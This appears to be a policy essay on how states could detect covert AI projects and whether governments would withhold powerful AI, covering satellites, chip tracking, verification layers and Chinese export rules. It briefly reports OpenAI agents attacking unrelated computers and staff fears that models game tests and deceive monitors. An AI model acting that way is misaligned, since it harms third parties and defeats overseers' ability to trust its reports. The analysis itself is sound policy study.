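States already watch each other's AI work. AI Frontiers says the United States has monitored China closely since about 2015, when Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 plan, and assumes that China watches American companies and government laboratories in the same way. Without an agreement, each side has to rely on the traces a project leaves. An agreement can add inspectors, but they need to know which sites to inspect.

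### What a large project leaves to be seen

A training run of 10²⁶ calculations needs about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the run would draw about 38 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment makes a data centre recognisable in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, while smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. This threshold rests on one open experiment, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have better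 images and other sources, so they may be able to detect smaller ones.

These results are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. These sizes matter because a cluster of 10,000 could finish the run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 290 days, and one of 100,000 in about 29.

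Finding a building is also easier than learning what goes on inside it. SpaceNews describes a 2025 report that counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China. Epoch AI admits in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Electricity records have the same weakness, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw large, steady loads just as data centres do. A foreign government would also need the utility's help to see those records.

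Private analysts can do some of the inspection. CivAI's *Weekly Links (12/5/25)* (2025) notes that Epoch AI detected a Chinese data centre from satellite images, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one independent check among several. Private organisations have also used commercial satellites to reveal Chinese missile sites. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* adds that China may have wanted observers to find them, so even a clear image can mislead people about what a rival is doing.

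### Following the chips

Sales records can trace more chips than satellites can. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of them, but its work on ownership traces 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

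A million chips would be enough for more than 30 projects of 29,000 chips each. But a million is the most that one hidden project could have, and many of the chips probably belong to small buyers whom nobody has tried to trace.

Smuggling leaves records too. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At the universities' price per chip, those shipments would be roughly 440 chips. This is good evidence that investigators can trace small purchases, but a frontier project needs far more chips. Epoch AI bases its estimate of total smuggling on indictments and journalism, which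 cover only the smugglers someone caught or noticed.

Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) reports that American officials have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to end up in China. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) reports that six tracking companies endorsed the proposed Chip Security Act in June, which would require location tracking for advanced chips. These companies stand to gain from the bill. Neither measure covers chips that China makes for itself.

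### What gave away the Soviet bomb

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive particles on a paper filter. Chemists identified them as products of nuclear fission and worked out that the explosion had happened in the last days of August. President Truman announced it on 23 September. A CIA estimate dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, so air sampling had detected a test that analysis of the Soviet programme had failed to predict.

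Training an AI model releases heat, but it releases nothing like those particles, which could drift across a border and prove what had produced them. The filters also detected only the test, not the years of work before it. The closest parallel in AI would be evidence that someone had used the system, such as a cyberattack beyond the ability of any known model, and by then the project would already have succeeded.

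### The research is harder to see than the training

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on AI research. It cites a study by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett, who found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips supply. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

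However, proving that an idea works at full scale takes far more chips. A covert project could therefore do much of its early research without leaving any physical sign, but would become easier to detect as it moved towards a finished model. An intelligence service that watches only for large data centres would learn of the project late, after the difficult ideas had been worked out.

### People who know the secret

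Scher thinks thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills to advance the frontier. An intelligence service could follow many of them individually. If forty prominent researchers stopped publishing, left their jobs and turned up nowhere else, that would be worth investigating. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A similar halt in AI publishing would be weaker evidence of a secret project, because companies also stop publishing to protect their methods from competitors.

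A large project also needs many people, and some of them may talk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay mainly about companies, argues that AI could remove this safeguard. The essay suggests that if AI systems do most of the research, a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. These AI workers could not resign or go home, and their employer could monitor everything they did.

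Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is then about 63% if 1,000 people know and about 5% if 50 do.

The essay raises objections to its own argument, including that a company may need customers to help improve its models and investors to pay for them, that foreign spies might discover the work anyway, and that the project would need computing power. A government can do without investors and, with some disadvantage, without customers, but it would still need the computing power. AI workers run on chips, so a project that replaces people with AI has fewer possible informants but uses more electricity. A reader added that any sudden gains would probably go to the largest developers, which outsiders could watch closely because there are few of them.

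AI agents might also expose a secret project by accident. The OpenAI agents that attacked unrelated computers in the summer of 2026 left evidence on machines that OpenAI did not own. If a state's secret project had agents that did the same, they would leave evidence that foreign investigators could examine.

An employee who announced that AI was massively speeding up research might not be believed, because many other people exaggerate what AI can do. Readers of the essay thought a convincing witness would need logs, model outputs or internal papers, and its author came to think credible warnings were somewhat more likely than before. A defector who reached a foreign intelligence service would be more easily believed than someone posting online, because the service could check the story against what it already knew.

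### How long there is to look

Suppose American intelligence has a 30% chance each year of finding a particular covert project. The chance of missing it three years in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which leaves a 66% chance of finding it. Over six months, the chance of finding it is only 16%. The yearly chance would have to be 75% to give an even chance of finding it within six months.

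A covert project might spend years acquiring chips and putting up buildings, then only months using AI to build much better AI. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that most of the construction would come before the rapid improvement began. Analysts would therefore have the most time to study the project during the buildup, when it looked most ordinary.

A search that finds nothing is some evidence that the hidden project doesn't exist. If a government starts by giving the project a 10% chance of existing, six months without a discovery should lower that to 8.5%, and three years should lower it to about 4%. A government that has looked hard for years therefore has good reason to worry less, but it can't rule the project out completely because the probability never reaches zero.

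The 30% is an assumption, and a different figure would change all of these results. The government could measure a similar figure at home by asking analysts to find American data centres and say what each one does, using only the kinds of information they can get about China. Officials who already knew the answers could then count the sites the analysts missed. The trial would probably overstate the analysts' ability, since American companies aren't hiding their data centres from their own government, but its result would be much better than a guess.

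### Why most alarms would be false

If one of China's 250 AI data centres hosted a covert project, analysts might check all 250 with a test that flags the real site 90% of the time and an ordinary site 5% of the time. They should expect about 0.9 correct alarms and 12.5 false ones, so a flagged site would have only a 7% chance of being the real one.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer. The odds before the test are 1 to 249. The test is 18 times as likely to flag the real site as an ordinary one, so the odds afterwards are 18 to 249. A second test of the same quality would raise the probability to 57% and a third to 96%, if the tests were independent. Independence is hard to achieve because guards, fences and missing records at an ordinary military base could set off all three.

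In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council describes a high-security military complex in Beijing of about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction. He speculates that it might hide a data centre for AGI. But a wartime command centre would also be large, guarded and partly underground. If 90% of hidden AI sites and 60% of secret command centres would fit this description, someone who initially saw a 2% chance that the complex hides an AI project should raise that estimate to only about 3%.

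Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and that a covert programme would try to conceal any. He is right, so the lack of evidence counts only a little against his theory, though it does not support it.

The alarm over a model called Ox Alpha lasted less than a week. It appeared without its developer's name on 20 August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where developers could use it for free and were impressed. Five days later, Euronews' *Mysterious, ultra-powerful AI system emerges as China closes in on the West* (2026) reported growing fears that China would swiftly overtake Western countries. On 26 August the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, confirmed to Bloomberg that it had made the model, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha 使用量超DeepSeek一倍*. Ox Alpha was a new version of the company's GLM series, and Z.ai released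 the weights as GLM-5.3-Flash, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports.

Many people online had guessed from the start that Zhipu made Ox Alpha, though one technology site later named Microsoft as another possibility. Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies had launched anonymous models earlier in the year, perhaps to test products before putting their names to them. A state that wanted to keep a powerful system secret would be unlikely to offer it free to strangers, so the launch was evidence of a marketing campaign and, if anything, slight evidence against a covert project.

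Z.ai's later disclosures were more useful. The company said in Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) that Chinese-made chips had handled every request during the test. Lianhe Zaobao adds that this was Z.ai's first attempt to serve a frontier model from a large cluster of domestic chips, and that the chips' memory remained a bottleneck. Running a finished model is easier than training one, but as Chinese companies move to domestic chips, American export records and trackers will cover less of China's computing power.

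### Who in Washington is supposed to look

Several American bodies share this work. The intelligence agencies collect secret information, and the White House told them in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to prioritize foreign frontier projects that might affect national security. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, is responsible for assessing adversaries' AI systems as well as American ones, but it can test only models it can obtain. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission investigates China's progress for Congress and publishes its findings.

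The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee's task comes closer than any other body's to the question of a hidden rival. It must study how advanced AI, including AGI, is likely to develop, assess how rivals are progressing towards it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee is made up of senior officials and cannot collect intelligence itself, so its assessment can be no better than what the intelligence agencies give it.

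"I assume that their best is behind the curtain," Kuiken, now the Commission's vice-chair, said of Chinese developers in May 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). He thought Americans should assume so at all times. This may be a prudent rule for planning, but it is a poor assessment because no discovery could change it. The steering committee could do better by estimating the probability that a secret project exists and how likely the agencies would have been to notice one.

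### What an agreement adds

Under an agreement, each country would declare its AI chips and let the other check them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three jobs: keeping declared chips from being used to break the rules, keeping new chips out of undeclared sites, and finding chips already there. They consider the first two feasible. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would also need access to China's own factories.

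Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing hidden chips to fail first, and the eight proposals they reviewed focus less on it than on declared sites. An agreement would still help, because a covert project that could not get new chips would be limited to those it had held back at the start.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan by Kokotajlo's group for a deal between the United States and China assumes that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the largest data centres are so conspicuous and customer records would lead to the rest. The group calculates that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. Of the 20.2 million chips that exist now, 1.5% is about 300,000, while Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million is about 5%. The figures differ partly because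 Koopmanschap and Barten rely on public information, while the plan assumes that both governments open their records.

Even 300,000 chips could train a model like those of 2026 many times over. The plan's safety therefore depends on the declared projects staying far ahead of the hidden one, and on the hidden one making few discoveries of its own. Better training methods would also let the hidden chips do more each year. *Additional research for Plan A*, by the same group, reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, so the decade is best read as one team's central guess.

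Checking what declared chips do is a separate problem, and much of the technology for it does not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They intend each layer to provide separate evidence, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. The layers differ in how much they can do about a site that nobody has declared:

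| Layer | Use against a covert project | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Little until inspectors find the chips | Unsolved technical and security problems; some chips may need replacing | Detailed records of what the chips did |
| Devices that tap the data passing between chips | Little until inspectors find the chips | Needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware | Models, code and training data |
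| Sensors that measure power use, combined with reruns of declared work | Little until inspectors find the chips | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate, trusted computers | Patterns of use, and code and data during reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Useful if an insider comes forward | Could start soon | Mainly what the informant reveals |
| Interviews with staff | Useful if inspectors know whom to question | Could start soon | Anything the staff know, including unrelated secrets |
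| National intelligence | Useful | Already in operation | Whatever the agencies can collect, without consent |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using monitoring technology at declared sites. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate by Kokotajlo's group that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

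### Looking for covert research under an agreement

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with restrictions on research, eight of which concern covert projects. Of the rest, twelve concern declared organisations, five concern declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably do most to uncover a covert project, and both could start without new technology.

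An agreement could make whistleblowing safer and more rewarding. The American financial regulator's programme pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests secure, anonymous channels for AI whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families. Asylum would probably matter more than money to a Chinese scientist whose government ran the project. Scher also suggests having inspectors interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. Polygraphs are a weaker option because scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

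Some checks on declared sites could catch a hidden project indirectly. A small secret laboratory might discover a new method but lack the chips to train a large model with it. If it used a large declared data centre instead, inspectors who reviewed the code there could find the unreported method. Such checks would not catch a project that had its own large secret site. Scher considers these sites the hardest part of the problem and expects them to become more dangerous once AI can do research without human experts.

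Inspectors with the right to visit undeclared sites could resolve a vague suspicion. With full access to the Beijing complex, for example, they could find out whether it contained a data centre. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility and the inspected state may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right. China would be very reluctant to let Americans inspect a wartime command centre, and the United States would be just as reluctant to open an equivalent site, so a refusal would be little evidence that China was hiding a data centre.

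Inspection also creates risks for a state that obeys the rules. Close access to training could reveal the methods that a rival would most like to steal, and a full register of chips would show that rival which buildings to attack in a war. Scher suggests that automated reviewers could read a company's code and report only violations, so that human inspectors never saw the rest. Each side would then have to trust that the reviewers were working properly and had seen all the code.

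China would expect the same access to American projects, including the unreleased systems at Anthropic and OpenAI that Washington itself knows only in part.

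## Would a government withhold the system?

A government that built a much more capable AI could sell it, boast about it or keep it secret. The drawback of secrecy is that a weapon can't deter rivals who don't know it exists. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks, but an American bomber sets off towards its target before the Soviets have announced the machine. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce the real problem of how a state can get any political benefit from a weapon that works only while it is secret.

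### When states reveal a secret weapon

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, later explained when states show such weapons and when they hide them. Revealing a weapon lets a rival take countermeasures, but hiding it leaves the rival misjudging the balance of power, with no reason to concede anything. Most earlier scholars thought this trade-off nearly always favoured secrecy. Green and Long think the case for secrecy is weaker in a long peacetime rivalry, when impressing rivals and allies may be worth more than surprise in a war that may never come. A state is more likely to reveal a weapon if it doubts that the rival could respond. It is also more likely to do so if it could duplicate the weapon, presumably because exposure would then do less harm.

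Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. The naval strategist Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes how Soviet submarines withdrew to protected waters near home as Western tracking improved. A navy that expects such a response has good reason to keep its best methods secret. But Holmes adds that a state can reveal part of a capability, such as by demonstrating that it can hit ships from hundreds of miles away while keeping the missile's technical data secret. He also warns that a weapon may perform badly or fail if its owner never practises with it under realistic conditions.

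Revealing a technology can also help it spread. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this risk in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. The risk is large in AI, as DeepSeek showed when it quickly matched OpenAI's o1.

Green and Long's reasoning gives different answers for different uses of AI:

| Use | What a rival could do if it knew | What the owner could gain by revealing it | Likely choice |
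|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Repair the flaws | Some deterrence | Hide the flaws, perhaps show the ability |
| Breaking codes | Change its codes | Very little | Hide |
| Designing weapons or materials | Copy the product or defend against it, often slowly | Deterrence or sales | Show the product, hide the method |
| Watching its own population | Very little | Obedience from people who know they are being watched | Show at home |
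| Doing AI research | Copy the methods, steal the model or sabotage the project | Prestige, investment and bargaining power | Hide, at least until the lead is secure |

Several of these are reasons to hide what the system produces. A government could admit that it had an AI able to find software flaws and still keep the flaws secret, although its rivals would then probably check their software more carefully. But if the AI could do AI research, news of it would itself help rivals and might provoke an attack. A government that expected its AI to build a much better successor would therefore have the strongest reason to keep the system secret.

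A government that wanted concessions, for example over Taiwan or chips, would have to convince the other side that its system was real. It could do this fairly easily, without publishing its method, by publishing a result that only a very strong system could have found.

### How long earlier secrets lasted

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept a major mathematical discovery, public-key cryptography, secret for 27 years. In 1970 its employee James Ellis showed that two people could in principle exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. American researchers published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, which ended any British advantage, but GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997. It had made little use of the discovery. Public-key cryptography became valuable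 mostly because companies built it into the internet, which a secret agency could not have done.

The F-117, an American stealth aircraft, first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Lockheed had flown a small test version in 1977, and in 1980 the Carter administration had acknowledged that the United States could make aircraft very hard for radar to see. Before the 1988 announcement, reporters had written about the F-117, and a toy company had sold a model kit with the wrong shape. The Air Force chose to reveal the aircraft, partly because it wanted to fly it in daylight. War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and the B-2 stealth bomber among America's successes in its competition with the Soviet Union. This is close to what Green and Long would predict, because Moscow could not quickly replace its air defences even after it knew about the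 F-117.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more alarming precedent. Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Moscow hid the programme's scale from Western governments for about 16 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

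These weapons could hardly deter anyone while they were secret, but Moscow could not reveal them without admitting that it had broken the treaty. An AI treaty would give a state that cheated the same reason to hide its system, even if the state would otherwise have revealed it. But the biological weapons treaty had no inspections, so its failure does not mean that a treaty with inspections would fail.

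The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret from the public for three years, until it bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, but largely failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. The physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin about Western bomb research in 1942, after he looked in Western journals for responses to his own work on fission and found none. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in autumn 1941. Chinese AI laboratories publish a great deal, so their silence would be stronger evidence of secret work than silence from American companies.

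These cases cannot show how long a secret usually lasts, because the best-kept secrets have never been uncovered and so are missing from the record. If GCHQ had never published its papers, historians would still think that the American researchers were first. The cases do show that a government can hide a large programme for more than a decade, and that a rival may learn about one long before the public does.

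### What American companies have held back

The United States is the clearest case so far of a country withholding strong AI, although it has done so mostly in public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, says that employees began using the model widely on 24 February. Anthropic had first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems, the first time it had done this before wide internal use. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it announced the model and gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to defend software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company restricted access largely because of the model's hacking abilities, although its safety policy did not require it to.

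Anthropic published about 245 pages on a model that the public could not use. By demonstrating the capability and keeping the weights, the company did what Holmes recommends to navies. Anthropic also set prices for Glasswing participants of $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produces, so an owner can withhold a model from the public and still earn money from it.

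*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the view that AI's power is outgrowing human control. Outsiders know of some unreleased systems because their owners published results from them, such as Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Daily Sabah also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. A company has good reason to announce a theorem because it brings prestige, but an intelligence agency using the same kind of system to look for software flaws would not have that reason to publish. Outsiders can therefore infer little from published results about how many such systems exist.

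Anthropic staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. According to Daily Sabah, they worry that the models learn to game the tests used in training and give human monitors deceptive explanations. An owner may therefore withhold a system out of distrust, with no plan to use it against anybody. Green and Long's account does not cover this motive. A Chinese company might do the same, and to Washington that would look much like preparation for an attack. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that keeping such a model inside the company does not make it safe.

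### Washington's order in June

The American government went further than Anthropic had. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for the general public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

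*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials imposed the controls after Amazon found what the government considered a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* says Washington let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on future releases. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for safety testing but objected to the government choosing his customers.

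Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order shows that a government can withdraw a private model from the public in a single evening, without owning the company or building a laboratory. But customers noticed at once, and Anthropic published its objections the same day. To keep such a model secret, a government would have to step in before the launch and rely on the company's staff to say nothing.

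### How China responded

Chinese officials treated Mythos as a threat and asked for access to it, while Chinese companies promised to match it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have a model at Mythos's level before the end of the year. Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that a developer had found code in the tool that checked whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. Anthropic said the code was meant to prevent distillation and promised to remove it. A commentary in China-US Focus criticised the United States for letting a few companies decide who may use such powerful technology.

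Beijing also began to consider limits on its own companies, although ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that publishing weights won Chinese developers trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. In July, President Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At about the same time, the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

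This openness could end. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment in Chinese AI with minimal regulation, and Beijing has added many rules since. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, compares Xi's speech to the one at Davos in 2017, where Xi promised open trade shortly before China put economic pressure on South Korea. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also need money for research, and unlike Nvidia, which sells chips, they have no large business that would profit from giving models away. This gives them a reason to sell access to closed models, but not to hide a model altogether, which would be profitable only if a government replaced the lost customers.

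### What came of the Commerce Ministry's talks

At the Commerce Ministry's summer talks with AI companies, officials discussed foreign access to the companies' models and, The Straits Times reports, treating any leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. Such a rule would have come close to creating the hidden systems that Washington fears.

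The ministry's draft was much milder. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that met any of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, another name for weights.
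- It ranks among the world's ten best in certain abilities.

The draft would ban some exports completely, including AI tools for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

Foreigners could still use a restricted model over the internet, because the draft does not count that as an export. The draft also exempts technology that a company has already made public, and open-source work may qualify for automatic licences. Comments closed on 15 November, and on 20 November Akin wrote that the scope of the controls was still unsettled. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while they wait for the final version.

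ChinaTalk notes that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ calculations by 20 October, but four had passed two trillion parameters. It adds that companies have a reason to publish large models before the draft rule becomes final. For now, the draft therefore encourages some companies to disclose more.

Some companies have since held more back. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models. Chinese models may therefore do worse on hacking tests partly because their developers deliberately limited them. A developer still has a stronger version internally if it added the restrictions after training, but not if it removed hacking material from the data before training.

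### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

In July four ChinaTalk writers imagined what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. In one scenario, "let it rip", the company publishes the weights as usual, and regulators react later. In another, a Chinese version of Glasswing, ministries and large state companies get the model before private companies and the public.

The "black box" is the scenario closest to a hidden rival. The government learns before release that Z.ai's new model is exceptional and takes exclusive use of the full version. Z.ai releases a weakened version and still looks like an ordinary company, while its vetted government researchers surrender their passports. The state pays Z.ai well and persuades other developers to hand over computing power. Outsiders hear rumours but have no proof until hacking attacks increase, mostly against countries with weaker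 defences than the United States.

The writers gave these probabilities:

| Writer | Let it rip | Chinese Glasswing | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Zhang, who wrote the black-box scenario, bases her estimate partly on history. China kept its nuclear and satellite programmes highly classified at first, and Mao moved defence industries to remote western regions to hide them from American and Soviet observers. This precedent is weaker evidence than it seems, because American aircraft and satellites photographed the nuclear programme, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that a test might be near, just over two weeks before China carried one out in October 1964. Zhang replies that an AI model is easier to hide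 than a factory.

She makes a better argument in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. China has many laboratories, so the government could withhold one company's best model and let other companies compete abroad once they caught up. It would lose some sales and prestige, but only for a while. She also found official guidance from October 2025 under which agencies should put secret information only into AI models suited to handling it. This implies such models exist, but they could easily be ordinary models running on isolated government computers, so the guidance is only slight evidence of a hidden frontier system.

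Her colleagues doubt that Beijing would take over a successful laboratory. Schneider thinks Xi learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs by itself. Zakaria says the government would have to know that a model was exceptional, but he sees no sign that regulators test for hacking ability. Zhang answers that regulators probably learn much more from informal contact with the companies than the written rules suggest. Two outside specialists, Kevin Xu and Matt Sheehan, told ChinaTalk that they expected a staged release similar to Glasswing but led by the state.

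The average estimate for the black box is well below even odds. If each of the four claims in the hidden-rival scenario has even odds, the chance that all are true is one in 16. Lowering this claim to 22.5% reduces that chance to about one in 36. But the writers were considering a model that matched an existing American one. A model ahead of every other would be more valuable to hide, so their figures may be too low for that case. It would also earn more from customers and bring more national pride, which might tempt Beijing to reveal it.

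### Models that never leave the building

Current laws apply mostly to models that reach the public. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover organisations that develop or use it without offering a service to the Chinese public. The new registration rule applies to exports, so neither covers a model that stays inside a Chinese ministry. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

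American rules cover a little more of what happens inside companies. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The June export order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using two models, but it did not require the company to disclose anything new. None of these rules would require a government to tell other countries about its own system.

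### What would settle the question

The first Chinese model at Mythos's level will be the best test. Tang predicted it would arrive by the end of December, and a forecast cited by ChinaTalk is for February 2027. If the developer publishes the full weights, Beijing either did not see the danger in time or valued openness more. If ministries get the model months before anyone else and the government says so, China is following the American pattern.

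A weakened public version would be harder to interpret, since Chinese companies now weaken some models anyway. If the black box would lead to such a release 90% of the time and the other two scenarios 60% of the time, seeing one would raise the average estimate for the black box only from 22.5% to about 30%. A leading laboratory that stopped publishing research while its staff and computing power kept growing would be stronger evidence, especially if unexplained hacking attacks increased at the same time.

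The final export rule will also help show whether Beijing would withhold its best models. Automatic licences for open weights would suggest that it still wants the world to use them. If officials routinely refused licences, or adopted the legal experts' proposal to bar some models from release, Chinese companies would have to withhold models that they now publish.

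## Possible uses in materials science and chemistry

A rival with a secret and much more capable AI could use it to design a better battery, a tougher alloy or a cheaper way to make fuel. Even if the design were perfect, how much the rival gained, and whether it could keep the gain secret, would depend on what it took to make the material, test it and produce it by the tonne.

### From a design to a finished part

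A new material usually goes through five stages:

1. Researchers choose the atoms and their arrangement, and calculate whether the structure should hold together and do something useful.
2. Chemists find a recipe that produces it.
3. Laboratories test samples, first to confirm what they have made and then to see how it stands up to heat, strain and long use.
4. Engineers turn a recipe for a few grams into a process for tonnes.
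5. Manufacturers, and often regulators or armed forces, approve the material and build it into products.

The American government's Materials Genome Initiative, launched in 2011, estimated that the whole process took 10 to 20 years. AI has changed the design stage most. It also helps with synthesis and testing, mainly by directing robots and interpreting measurements, but has so far done little for the last two stages.

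### What AI has designed and what chemists have made

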